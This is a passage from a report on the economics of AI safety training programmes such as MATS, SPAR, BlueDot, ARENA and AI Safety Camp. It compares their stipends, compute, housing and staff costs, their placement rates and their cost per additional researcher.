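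A local group with a paid organiser may be no cheaper than BlueDot. If an organiser earns $60,000 a year and spends half their time teaching 40 people, the salary alone comes to $750 per learner. Gaspar also warns that local courses probably won't run as smoothly as BlueDot's. He advises inexperienced student organisers to send professionals over 30 to BlueDot rather than make them the only professional in a group of students.

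Local courses can still reach people whom BlueDot doesn't. Many participants in AI Safety Hungary's online course told the organisers they were grateful for it because they had missed BlueDot's deadline or BlueDot had rejected them. A volunteer group that already has facilitators might spend nothing extra to teach eight of these people, whereas BlueDot would have to pay a facilitator at least $750.

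## Housing, stipends, compute and staff compared

A MATS fellow in summer 2024 cost about $44,500, while a SPAR mentee costs about $800. The MATS figure includes the year's spending from its tax return and a $12,000 stipend. Staff account for 32% of the difference and stipends for 27%. Housing, food, travel and offices account for up to 32%, though that figure may include some computing. Most of the rest went to contractors and professional fees. Computing was probably one of the smaller costs in 2024, but MATS has since raised its computing allowance so much that computing could become the largest cost.

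### Stipends

Fellowships last between ten weeks and about five months, so the table gives weekly rates. MATS seems to count four weeks as a month, since it offers summer 2027 fellows $19,200 for twelve weeks, three times the $6,400 a month it offers the winter cohort. The table does the same for MATS, uses calendar months for the others and converts pounds at $1.35.

| Programme | Length | Stipend per week | Compute allowance per week | Housing |
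|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250 | $1,000 | Yes |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $1,250 | $2,000 | Yes |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,600 | $2,000–4,000 | Yes |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks | $1,560 | Not stated | None listed |
| Astra Fellowship, from September 2026 | about 5 months | $1,940 | $3,460 | None listed |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 | $3,460 | None listed |

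MATS gave its summer 2026 fellows $15,000. It offered autumn fellows $5,000 a month, which is the same weekly rate, but they received $12,500 in total because their cohort was two weeks shorter. The winter 2027 stipend is 28% higher. With 120 fellows in each of three cohorts, that rise would cost about $1.4 million a year. Fellows who stay on for the extension get $7,680 a month, according to MATS, or $46,000 to $92,000 over six to twelve months.

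LASR Labs now pays participants £15,000, which is nearly the same per week in dollars as MATS pays, but LASR participants pay their own rent. If a room costs £250 to £400 a week, they would have about $1,020 to $1,220 a week left.

The Astra Fellowship, run by the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, pays $8,400 a month, or $42,000 over five months, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. In winter 2023–24, Constellation and MATS both paid $30 an hour. Constellation now pays about $48 an hour and MATS about $40, but MATS also provides a room, which is probably worth more than the $340 weekly difference in pay.

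Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays its fellows far more, at $3,850 a week in the United States, or about $67,000 over four months. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives the same terms for the cohort due to start in September or October 2026. Anthropic looks for people who would be interested in working there full-time, so part of the stipend may be a recruitment cost. Fellows in Britain get £2,310 a week, about $3,120, which is 19% less than fellows in Berkeley get.

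MATS paid participants in its summer 2023 programme $40 an hour, and later asked alumni for the lowest rate they would have accepted. The average answer was $13.50, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. MATS then cut the rate to $30, which would have been enough for 85% of those surveyed. Some alumni who gave low figures had savings or a job to return to, and others cited the free housing and food.

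The survey probably understates the risk of low stipends, because MATS could survey only people who had accepted $40 an hour and already knew how useful the programme had been to them. Setting a single rate at the survey average would also have kept away anyone who wanted more than that. The winter 2027 rate is back at $40 an hour, not adjusted for inflation. Paying $30 instead would save $4,800 per fellow.

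Stipends account for about 37% of the gap in cost per participant between MATS in 2024 and ARENA, which doesn't pay them. Without stipends, MATS would still have cost $32,500 per fellow, more than two and a half times as much as ARENA.

### The dispute over AI Safety Camp's stipends

Part-time participants can more easily do without a stipend, and people who know AI Safety Camp well disagree about whether it should pay one. The extra $230,000 that the camp wanted for its eleventh edition, which included administrative fees of 9%, would have paid stipends to 40 research leads and about 150 team members.

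A former participant argued on The Field Building Blog that the money for stipends would be much better spent on organisers' salaries, because SPAR succeeds without stipends, the camp has run editions without them, and many able early-career people will take part for free. The former participant had accepted about $900 from the camp for extra financial security while waiting for a grant decision, but thought the camp should have kept the money to stay open longer.

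The organisers argue that stipends make participants more committed and let young researchers concentrate on the project instead of taking side jobs. They also expect stipends to reduce their own workload, but that alone can't justify the cost, since hiring a third organiser would allow more projects for much less money.

The argument about side jobs is better. A stipend of $1,000 replaces 67 hours of work at $15 an hour, about half of the 130 hours a participant spends on the project at ten hours a week. At $5 an hour, it replaces 200 hours, more than the project takes. The same payment frees more time where wages are lower, which supports how the camp chose recipients for its tenth edition. Ellen told the critic that the camp had offered $1,000 to 42 participants from low-income countries who had asked for a stipend, a handful of whom had written to say that money was tight.

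The camp turned down another 81 requests. Granting them all at $1,000 each would have cost $88,000 with fees, nearly half of what it spent on the whole edition. The critic objected, correctly, that a student in Cambridge who struggles to buy groceries may need the $1,000 more than a student in a poorer country whose parents help out. But judging each request individually would take organisers' time, which the camp is already short of.

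A donor with a small sum should pay for organisers first, because stipends are no use if the camp doesn't run. Ellen agreed that the online camp had run fine without stipends. Once the organisers have salaries, stipends for people in low-income countries seem a reasonable next step. The case for stipends is stronger in full-time programmes, since most graduates of ML Safety Scholars said they wouldn't have taken part without one.

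Stipends came to about $510 per participant in the camp's tenth edition, slightly more than the whole difference in cost between the camp and SPAR.

### Compute

MATS roughly doubled its weekly compute allowance between summer and autumn 2026, from $12,000 for twelve weeks to $8,000 a month. In winter 2027, fellows on technical tracks can spend up to $48,000 over twelve weeks, about twice the autumn rate, and fellows on other tracks can spend up to $24,000. For summer 2027, MATS advertises $24,000 and doesn't mention a higher limit for technical work.

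Anthropic's fellows get about $15,000 a month for compute, and Astra's empirical fellows get up to the same amount. Over the full programme, that comes to about $60,000 for each Anthropic fellow, nearly as much as their stipend, and up to $75,000 for each Astra fellow, which is more than their stipend. Astra's strategy and governance fellows need much less compute. Constellation, which runs Astra, offers them $2,000 to travel to workshops and conferences.

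Actual spending depends on how fellows work. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a former fellow describes using 32 GPUs, the processors that run most AI experiments, for half an hour at a time to get results sooner. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, each run would cost $48, so $1,000 a week would pay for about 20 runs and $4,000 for about 80. The fellow's team used far more computing than expected, though the fellow thought they could have been a lot more careful. A higher allowance will therefore probably increase spending, even if few people reach the limit.

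Grants for research expenses give a better idea of compute costs, although they can cover other expenses too. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* records $660,000 for projects in the winter 2024–25 cohort. MATS expected 80 fellows, so that is $8,250 each, or $825 a week over ten weeks.

There was more research money than this. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* mentions two grants totaling $2,321,550 for the same cohort's projects, which may include the $660,000. They come to $29,000 per fellow, or $2,900 a week. That is nearly three times the summer 2026 allowance, so some of the money probably paid for extensions or later cohorts.

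Open Philanthropy's other grants for the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts, including the stipend money it gave AI Safety Support, come to about $33,900 per fellow. Research expenses would therefore be 20% of its spending on a winter fellow if they were $8,250, or 46% if they were $29,000.

AI companies also give MATS free access to their models. MATS values Anthropic's credits from late 2024 at $35,000, Google's from November 2025 at $100,000, and OpenAI's gift of ChatGPT Pro and Codex access in March 2026 at $120,000. Thinking Machines gave research credits in 2025, but MATS lists no value for them. If one cohort of 120 used all of OpenAI's gift, it would be worth $1,000 per fellow, a twelfth of the summer 2026 allowance. Tax filings may not include these gifts, since the copy of MATS's 2024 return on Siviq shows no non-cash contributions.

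Remote programmes mostly pay for computing on request. SPAR funds it for some projects that apply, and the critic of AI Safety Camp's stipends praised SPAR for giving several thousand dollars of credits to teams that need them. A team of four that received $3,000 would get $750 per mentee. In AI Safety Camp's tenth edition, the teams together spent only $2,000 on expenses of any kind, or about $60 per project.

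If a MATS fellow uses $8,250 of compute and a SPAR mentee uses $500, compute adds $7,750 to the difference in cost between them, less than the stipend adds. It could add much more under MATS's newest terms, which allow a technical fellow up to $48,000 of compute. A fellow who used all of it would cost more in compute alone than MATS spent in total per fellow in summer 2024.

### Housing, food and offices

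MATS hasn't published its housing costs, so any estimate has to subtract other known costs from the cost per fellow. Kidd put the cost of one more fellow in 2026 at $40,800 but did not say whether this includes compute. If it includes the full $12,000 compute allowance, subtracting that and the $15,000 stipend leaves $13,800 for housing, food, travel and everything else. If it excludes compute, subtracting only the stipend leaves $25,800.

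Kidd's figure probably includes computing. In 2024 MATS spent about $13,900 per summer fellow on programme expenses, travel and offices. If the $25,800 covered only these costs, they would have risen by 86% in two years. Computing could also explain why the marginal cost rose from $24,400 in summer 2024 to $35,000 in summer 2025 while the stipend stayed the same, because an allowance of $1,000 a week would have added $10,000 over ten weeks. The separate research grants leave some doubt, because MATS may have budgeted for computing separately and left it out of Kidd's figure.

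The $13,800 has to cover what *Applying to MATS* promises each fellow, which is a private room, catered meals, travel to and from the programme, and office space.

Office space is harder to price because programmes share it. LISA, the London office where ARENA teaches, also hosts LASR Labs, Pivotal and several research organisations, and Astra uses it as a second base. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* records a grant of £1,268,000 ($1,647,005) to LISA in March 2025. Open Philanthropy had previously given LISA £563,600 for general support and £640,000 over two years for the office.

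If the 2025 grant paid for 100 desks for one year, each desk cost £244 a week. At that rate, a thirteen-week place at LASR would use £3,170 of office space, and the average stay at ARENA would use £1,170, or 12% of ARENA's £10,070 per participant. These amounts are additional to the programmes' own costs if LISA provides the desks free, but if it charges rent, some or all of the cost is already in their budgets. The cost per desk would be lower if LISA had more than 100 desks or spent some of the grant on other work.

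The next table compares the $13,800 with prices in Berkeley and London. It assumes that a furnished room on a short let costs $500 to $750 a week in Berkeley and £250 to £400 in London, and that food costs $30 a day. The travel cost is the average from MATS's 2024 return, and the desk cost in both cities is LISA's estimated cost. Pounds are converted at $1.30, the rate when LISA received its grant.

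| Cost of 12 weeks for one fellow | Berkeley | London |
|---|---|---|
| Private room | $6,000–9,000 | $3,900–6,200 |
| Food | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Travel | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Desk | $3,800 | $3,800 |
| Total | $13,700–16,700 | $11,600–13,900 |

The $13,800 figure is near the bottom of the range for Berkeley and the top of the range for London, so it is plausible for a programme that runs in both cities. It leaves little or nothing for staff. On these assumptions, a place in London costs $2,100 to $2,800 less than one in Berkeley, but the difference comes entirely from the assumed rents, so a funder should check them against real quotes.

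Using one building for housing and work can save money. In winter 2023–24, MATS used Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley, for both. Most fellows liked it, though one mentor complained of having to meet fellows on a couch in a public area because there weren't enough meeting rooms.

Remote programmes avoid nearly all of these costs, which make up about a third of Kidd's $40,800. Bootcamps have the same costs for a shorter time. At the London prices above, a room, food and travel for 4.8 weeks would cost ARENA £3,100 to £3,800 per participant, or 30% to 37% of its grant. The rest would cover teachers, organisers, curriculum and other expenses.

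Kidd's $40,800 figure is out of date for 2027. If other costs stay at $13,800, the new $19,200 stipend brings the cost of one more fellow to $33,000, excluding compute. Using the full compute allowance would raise that to $57,000, or $81,000 on a technical track.

### Staff

MATS's staff cost $14,300 per summer fellow in 2024. That was 44% of the spending in its own accounts, or 32% if the stipends paid by AI Safety Support are included. Its tax return lists 27 employees, or one for every 3.3 fellows, but this includes anyone who worked there at any time in the year. If a full-time employee cost $100,000 on average, MATS's staff budget would have paid for about 13 people, or one for every seven fellows.

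Other programmes need far fewer staff. The table uses the staffing estimates from earlier sections to show how many participants a programme takes per year of full-time staff work.

| Programme | Staff cost per participant | Participants per year of full-time work |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | $14,300 | 7 |
| AI Safety Camp, tenth edition | $730 | 115 |
| ML4Good | $580, plus contract teachers | 120, excluding teachers |
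| SPAR, autumn 2025 | $240–360 | 410–620 |
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 | $500, including facilitators | 440, excluding facilitators |

MATS spends nearly 30 times as much on staff per participant as BlueDot does. But staff make up about 70% of BlueDot's cost per participant, more than twice their share at MATS, only because BlueDot pays for little else. A funder who judged programmes by the share they spend on staff would therefore rank BlueDot as more wasteful than MATS.

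Part of MATS's extra cost comes from employing research managers, who meet fellows every week to discuss their progress and tell mentors about problems. After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked fellows and mentors how large a grant they would have valued as much as this help. Fellows' answers averaged $1,711 and mentors' averaged $5,900. The total across both groups was about $184,000.

MATS hasn't published the cost of research management, but it can be roughly estimated from the staffing of its extension that spring. MATS had expanded the research management team for the London group to two full-time staff for about 20 fellows. At that ratio, and at $100,000 a year per manager, ten weeks of research management for 63 fellows would cost about $121,000, or $1,900 per fellow.

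By that estimate, research management was worth more than it cost, but the result depends on a few people who gave very high answers. If every fellow had given the median answer of $1,000 and every mentor the median of $3,000, the total would have been about $101,000, slightly less than the cost. Research management accounts for only about an eighth of MATS's staff cost per fellow. The rest pays for work such as recruiting mentors, selecting fellows, arranging housing and running events.

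MATS could probably save some staff time by giving fellows a housing allowance and letting them find their own rooms, as LASR in effect does. Finding a room would be harder for fellows who come from abroad for only twelve weeks.

### Costs per participant and per hour

The final table collects the estimates for every format. A question mark means there isn't enough information for an estimate. Percentages are shares of the cost per participant, and some don't add up to 100% because of spending on contractors, advertising, software and other things. The shares for MATS in summer 2024 use $44,500 as the total, and those for 2025–26 combine the rough total of $60,000 with the terms for summer 2026. LASR's share is a percentage of its programme grant alone.

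The hourly figures assume eight-hour days at ML4Good and about 285 hours of work for each graduate of ML Safety Scholars. An hour at MATS in 2024 cost funders roughly 20 times as much as an hour at SPAR. The gap per participant is larger because MATS fellows train for longer. An hour at ARENA cost more than half as much as an hour at MATS, even without a stipend.

| Programme | Cost per participant | Cost per hour | Stipend | Compute | Housing, food, travel and office | Staff |
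|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2024 | $39,000–46,500 | $98–116 | 27% | ? | up to 31% | 32% |
| MATS, 2025–26 | about $60,000 | $125 | 25% | up to 20% | about 23% | up to 32% |
| LASR Labs, 2024 | at least $14,400–19,200 | at least $28–37 | 72–96% | ? | ? | ? |
| ARENA, 2025 grant | $12,350 | $65 | none | ? | 30–37%, excluding office | ? |
| ML4Good | about $2,430 | $38 | none | ? | ? | at least 24% |
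| Finnish bootcamp | $890, excluding travel and staff | ? | none | 22% | 70% | not counted |
| ML Safety Scholars | $5,240 per graduate | $18 | 76–86% | ? | none | ? |
| AI Safety Camp, tenth edition | $1,260 | $10 | 40% | about 1% | none | 58% |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | about $800 | $5 | none | about 60% | none | about 40% |
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 | about $700 | $23 | none | none | none | about 70% |

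## How many participants go on to AI safety work

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety, and LASR Labs reports 90%. BlueDot Impact found that 37% of the people on its 2022 online course were working in the field about two years later. Fellowships choose people who are already close to a job in the field, so these shares don't mean that fellowships are twice as effective as courses. BlueDot estimated that only 20 people, about 6% of its cohort, were working on AI safety because of the course. None of these programmes has published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part.

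### What each programme reports

| Programme | Reported share | Asked and answered | Time since the programme | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | About 157 asked, 72 answered | About six months to two years | Working, interning or researching independently on alignment or control |
| MATS, current claim | About 80% | Not stated | At least a year | Working directly in AI safety or security |
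| LASR Labs | 90% | Not stated | Not stated | Having "gone on to work in" AI safety or security |
| ARENA 8.0 | 23% | 26 asked, 26 answered | None (last day) | A confirmed full-time job starting within four months |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 37% | 342 offered places | About two years | Working roughly full-time on AI safety |
| BlueDot, current claim | 25% | Not stated | Six months | An "impactful role", undefined |

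Missing details are common in this field. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including all of those in the table. Only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began.

For its 2024 survey, MATS wrote to alumni of its first four cohorts, and 46% answered. Of those 72 people, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend or limiting the damage if they don't. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which could mean living on a grant or on savings. Including them brings the total to 78%, but a funder who counts only jobs and internships would use 49%.

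About 85 alumni didn't answer the survey. The true share was 36% if none of them worked in the field and 90% if all of them did. People who had left the field had less reason to fill in the form, so the true share was probably somewhat below 78%. MATS said it was also looking up where every alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the current 80% figure comes from that search, it is better evidence than the survey, but MATS doesn't explain how it got the number. Another MATS announcement limits the 80% figure to people who finished before 2025, which would be roughly 310 alumni.

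MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, but the results are hard to use. In a breakdown of 106 responses, MATS reports that about 95% were at AI safety organisations and about 81% were at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Its written summary, however, gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more. Nearly a third of the 106 came from the summer 2025 cohort or its extension, so they had just finished the fellowship or were still in it. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to respond.

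LASR's 90% figure is harder to assess because Thomas-Walters found it only in recruitment posts and LASR has published no impact report. LASR Labs mentions alumni at the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and OpenAI, and others who do safety research as part of a doctorate. Counting doctoral students is reasonable, but some may have started their doctorates before they came to LASR.

ARENA gets an answer from everyone, but it asks on the last day of the course.

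| Run | Applications | Participants | Had a safety job or offer | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, autumn 2024 | About 350 | 33 | 4 | 24 |
| 5.0, spring 2025 | About 350 | 28 | 8 | 19 |
| 6.0, autumn 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 4 | 23 |
| 7.0, winter 2026 | About 370 | 29 | None reported | 28 |
| 8.0, summer 2026 | 571 | 26 | 6 | 19 |

Across the five runs, 22 of 143 participants had a job or an offer, and nearly all the rest said they were looking or would look. Not all 22 can be credited to the course, since ARENA notes that most of the eight people in 5.0 and all six in 8.0 already had their offers when they arrived. But three participants in the two 2026 runs were in hiring processes that they traced directly to their time at ARENA or in its shared office. Asking all 143 people again a year after their course would be far more informative, and most of the answers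 are probably on LinkedIn.

There is very little evidence on how many SPAR participants go on to AI safety work. According to Thomas-Walters, Kairos raised its $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. SPAR had 309 mentees in autumn 2025 alone, and some of the 80 may have come from Kairos's other programmes.

ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment it had used earlier in a funding application. In a comment to Thomas-Walters, the organisation said it had chosen its outcome measures before surveying alumni, reported the response rate, tried to estimate results for people who didn't respond, and included the full cost of each outcome. It had no comparison group but aimed to have one for its next cohort. Neither LASR nor BlueDot offers as much on method for its headline figure.

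### Who gets in

| Programme | Round | Applications | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| ARENA | 8.0, summer 2026 | 571 | 30–35 | 5–6% |
| SPAR | 2026 | 6,000 | Well over 500 | Over 8% |
| ML4Good | Typical bootcamp | 130–150 | About 20 | 13–15% |
| BlueDot | Alignment course, March 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 28% |
| BlueDot | Alignment course, 2022 | 450 | 342 | 76% |

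MATS's figures come from its *How many applicants made it to each stage*. For summer 2024, MATS expected to accept 3% to 5% of 1,220 applicants, or 37 to 61 people. The cohort had about 90 fellows, or about 7% of applicants. Kidd has also given an acceptance rate of about 15%, probably for earlier cohorts.

BlueDot is less selective than the other programs, though it is much more selective than it was in 2022. SPAR rejects a larger share of applicants than ML4Good does, even though SPAR is remote and costs funders less per participant. Acceptance rates are only a rough guide to participants' strength, since a short application form attracts more casual applicants than a coding test does.

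The programmes' selection criteria are a bigger problem than their rejection rates. The criteria are sensible, but they favour the people most likely to end up in AI safety without any help. ARENA looks for people who are likely to pursue AI safety instead of general AI development. Carolina Oliveira told Gaspar that ML4Good's interviews are mainly about motivation and future plans. LASR considers itself a good fit for people who hope to join a technical safety team within a year.

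Many participants were already in AI safety before their training began. Eight of the 26 people in ARENA 8.0 came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. On average, participants in that run rated their confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them at 7.4 out of 10 before the course and 8.7 after it. BlueDot's 2022 course was much less selective, but 18 of its participants were already working on AI safety when it began.

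If a fellowship places 80% of its fellows in the field, and 70% would have entered it anyway, the fellowship adds ten people per hundred. An online course that places 37%, when 31% would have entered the field anyway, adds six. The programmes' placement rates are 43 percentage points apart, but the fellowship adds only four more people per hundred participants than the course. The 70% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for any fellowship.

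Thomas-Walters also points out that even if a programme brings a new person into the field, the employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good. She cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026 and thinks the field is shorter of senior mentors and experienced managers than of junior researchers. If junior researchers are plentiful, some placements only change who gets the job. In those cases, a programme could still save employers time by identifying good candidates, but it wouldn't add a researcher to the field.

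### What participants would have done otherwise

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows how they might have spent that winter without the programme, and let them choose more than one answer. According to Rocket and colleagues, 24% might have done alignment research anyway, independently and without a mentor, and 21% might have worked at a technology company outside the field. The question covered only that winter, so fellows who might have worked at a technology company could still have moved into AI safety later.

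Kidd argues that without MATS, a junior researcher would realistically apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He adds that many rejected applicants are very capable and can't find anything better. If he is right, many fellows would have kept trying to enter the field anyway, and MATS mainly affects how quickly they get in and how good their research is. This fits his reply to Thomas-Walters, where he said the programme's main goal was to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. Counting only people who would never have entered the field without MATS would miss most of that benefit.

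MATS has some evidence on how much it speeds up publications, rather than careers. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. MATS also reports that 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme, but this figure is hard to interpret because it combines two quite different answers. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers share their work.

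Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of alumni in the same survey said they would have come without a stipend. She suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway, in which case MATS may be measuring how well it selects participants. This seems right for some of them, but their willingness to attend MATS unpaid doesn't mean they could have got a job without it. Mentorship and contacts, which are hard to find alone, were among the main things they wanted from the programme.

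Counting only the people a programme brings into the field can understate its effect. Marius Hobbhahn was already doing AI safety research on a grant before he joined MATS in early 2023, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, so he would probably be counted as someone who would have entered the field anyway. But he said that Apollo Research, which he founded after MATS, definitely wouldn't exist without the programme. MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, and its effect on the field through each of them could be much larger than adding one researcher.

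BlueDot is the only one of these organisations that has estimated how many people entered the field because of its training. Between the start of the 2022 course and the 2024 survey, the number of participants working on AI safety rose from 18 to 123. BlueDot judged, based on survey answers and the career plans participants had given in 2022, that 20 of the 105 who had started since wouldn't otherwise be in the field. It thought the course had helped the other 85 find better opportunities or do better work.

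This estimate is more careful than most, because the 2022 plans were written before the outcomes were known. It could still be too high, because BlueDot was judging its own course and AI attracted much more attention in 2023, which may have drawn in people who had no plans to work on safety a year earlier. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the courses, wrote in 2024 that participants come because they are already interested, so an organiser will never know which of their later steps were due to the course.

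ARENA asks participants how long the material would have taken them to learn alone. Participants in ARENA 8.0 estimated 9.6 weeks on average, compared with five on the course, and the averages for earlier runs were between 9.3 and 10.8 weeks. This suggests that the course saves about a month of study. One participant thought the speed mattered less than the structure and motivation, without which they might not have learned the material at all. These answers don't show whether people who save a month are more likely to get a job in AI safety.

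### Comparing people just above and below the line

All 17 programmes in the audit reject most of their applicants, and Thomas-Walters proposes comparing those who barely missed out with those who barely got in. The two groups should be very similar, so a later difference in their careers is likely to be due to the programme. She suggests checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, using public profiles so that the result doesn't depend on who answers a survey. None of the 17 has published such a comparison.

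Some evidence suggests that applicants near the cut-off are alike. MATS (2026) found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well fellows did afterwards. Both results cover only accepted applicants, so they understate how well applications separate strong candidates from weak ones across the whole pool. They are more relevant to applicants near the cut-off.

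The 63 people MATS put on its waiting list for summer 2026 are a natural comparison group for the 126 it made offers to, but one cohort might be too small to show an effect. If 80% of the people with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list were in the field after 18 months, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 34 points. If 70% of those on the waiting list were in the field, the interval would run from about −3 to 23 points, which is consistent with no effect. Combining four cohorts of this size would narrow the second interval to between 3 and 17 points.

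ML4Good could make this comparison sooner. It turns down about half of the people it interviews, so 12 bootcamps a year would provide about 240 participants and 240 rejected interviewees. In groups that large, a real difference of ten percentage points would probably show up in one year of data. The comparison would somewhat favour the bootcamp, because ML4Good picks the more motivated half.

Some rejected applicants, however, will get into a later cohort or another fellowship. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 26%, had applied before. Some people on the waiting list presumably also take up places that others decline. These cases would make MATS's effect look smaller than it is, because the comparison would measure the value of getting into this particular cohort relative to whatever those people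 found instead.

Another objection is that the comparison covers only borderline participants. Someone who has worked with ML4Good commented that the top three people in a cohort of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that the bootcamp is mostly run for those three. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to borderline applicants. Both could be true. The borderline result is what matters to a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places, but it doesn't show whether the whole programme is worth funding.

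Another reader suggested that MATS admit one cohort at random from its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that with powerful AI perhaps only a few years away, MATS can't accept weaker cohorts or long waits for results. These are reasonable objections to a randomised trial, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants, which would take none of the mentors' time. MATS would need those applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

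Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the investigations. The largest funder may therefore know more about its impact than other donors can.

### Coefficient Giving's surveys of influences

Coefficient Giving has instead asked people in the field how they got there. Its 2020 and 2023 surveys each covered a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives results for the 329 respondents in 2023, who listed the four most important influences on their careers without being shown any options.

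| Influence | Respondents who listed it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity | 66 | 20% |
| MLAB or REMIX, Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| BlueDot's online AI safety course | 5 | 2% |

In all, 60% named at least one organisation or programme that the team was funding. This is decent evidence that deliberate efforts can change careers, but weak evidence about which training format does so best. Coefficient Giving found some respondents through the programmes, and people may have thought of its grantees because they knew who was asking. The answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small. The survey also left out almost everyone who took a course and then went into something else, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

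Redwood's bootcamps did well for their size. MLAB's two runs had room for about 70 people, while BlueDot offered 342 places in 2022 alone. Even allowing for REMIX's participants, seven mentions from a group perhaps a quarter of the size suggest a stronger influence per person. But the difference between seven and five mentions could easily be due to chance. Redwood's participants also spent weeks in Berkeley, near many of the organisations whose staff the survey was likely to reach.

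### ML4Good's comparison of formats

ML4Good is the only organisation in this report that says it chose its format after trying several. Oliveira told Gaspar that its founder experimented with hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp from 2022. She said the bootcamp was the most cost-effective way to persuade people to start working on AI safety full-time, so ML4Good concentrated on bootcamps.

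Oliveira gave no data to support this, and her account is second-hand because she wasn't there at the time. A proper comparison would need each format's cost, its number of participants, and how many of them were working in the field at some later date. The founder's judgement still deserves some weight, because he or she had run all four formats and had good reason to get the answer right before building an organisation around it.

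Even with good records, the result could be due to who signed up. People who give up eight days for a bootcamp are already quite serious, whereas anyone with a free evening can go to a talk. The early participants were also mostly students at the founder's university, and what worked for them may not work for the industry professionals ML4Good now wants to recruit. A fairer test would randomly assign bootcamp applicants to the bootcamp or an online course and check where they were working a year later.

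## The cost of each additional researcher

The cheap formats look like much better value than fellowships when judged only by the number of new researchers they add. AI Safety Camp probably costs $16,000 to $31,000 for each additional researcher, meaning someone who works in AI safety research but would not have done so without the programme. MATS spends $40,800 on one more fellow, so its cost per additional researcher couldn't fall below $30,000 even if none of its fellows would have entered the field otherwise. But the figures for the cheap formats depend on small percentages that nobody has measured well, and a count of new researchers leaves out much of what fellowships try to do.

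### The formula

The calculation is a single division:

cost per additional researcher = cost per participant ÷ share of participants who become additional researchers

If a programme costs $2,000 per participant and 4% of participants become additional researchers, each of those researchers costs $50,000.

A funder paying for a few more places should use the marginal cost. It should also estimate the share for the people who would fill those places, since they may be weaker candidates than the other participants.

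Both parts of the formula must also cover the same people. ML Safety Scholars cost $3,170 per student admitted and $5,240 per graduate. If five of its 63 graduates became additional researchers, that would be 4.8% of the 104 students admitted or 7.9% of graduates. Dividing each cost by the share for the same group gives $66,000 per researcher. Dividing the cost per student admitted by the share of graduates would wrongly give $40,000.

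The share of participants who enter the field because of a program is harder to estimate than the cost per participant, because it depends on how many would have entered anyway. If the true share is 3%, underestimating that number by three people per hundred raises the estimated share to 6% and halves the estimated cost of each additional researcher.

A funder who doesn't know the share can calculate the break-even rate, which is the share the programme would need to reach. It equals the cost per participant divided by the most the funder would pay for an additional researcher.

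### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is the only programme of this kind with a published outside estimate of its cost per additional researcher. The camp's organisers commissioned the estimate for $10,000, and Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research published it in January 2024. Two of Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment on the draft.

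Holton and Yagudin surveyed people from every edition of the camp, and 24 replied, about 10% of all participants. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them towards it, but that they were already heading that way.

Because enthusiastic people are more likely to answer surveys, the researchers also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, all held online. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or work that followed from it. They then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

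The table applies each result to the $1,260 per participant that the camp spent on its tenth edition.

| How Arb counted | Share | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| New authors in the tracked group | 20.8% | $6,100 |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 16.7% | $7,600 |
| New authors without earlier research experience | 7.9% | $15,900 |
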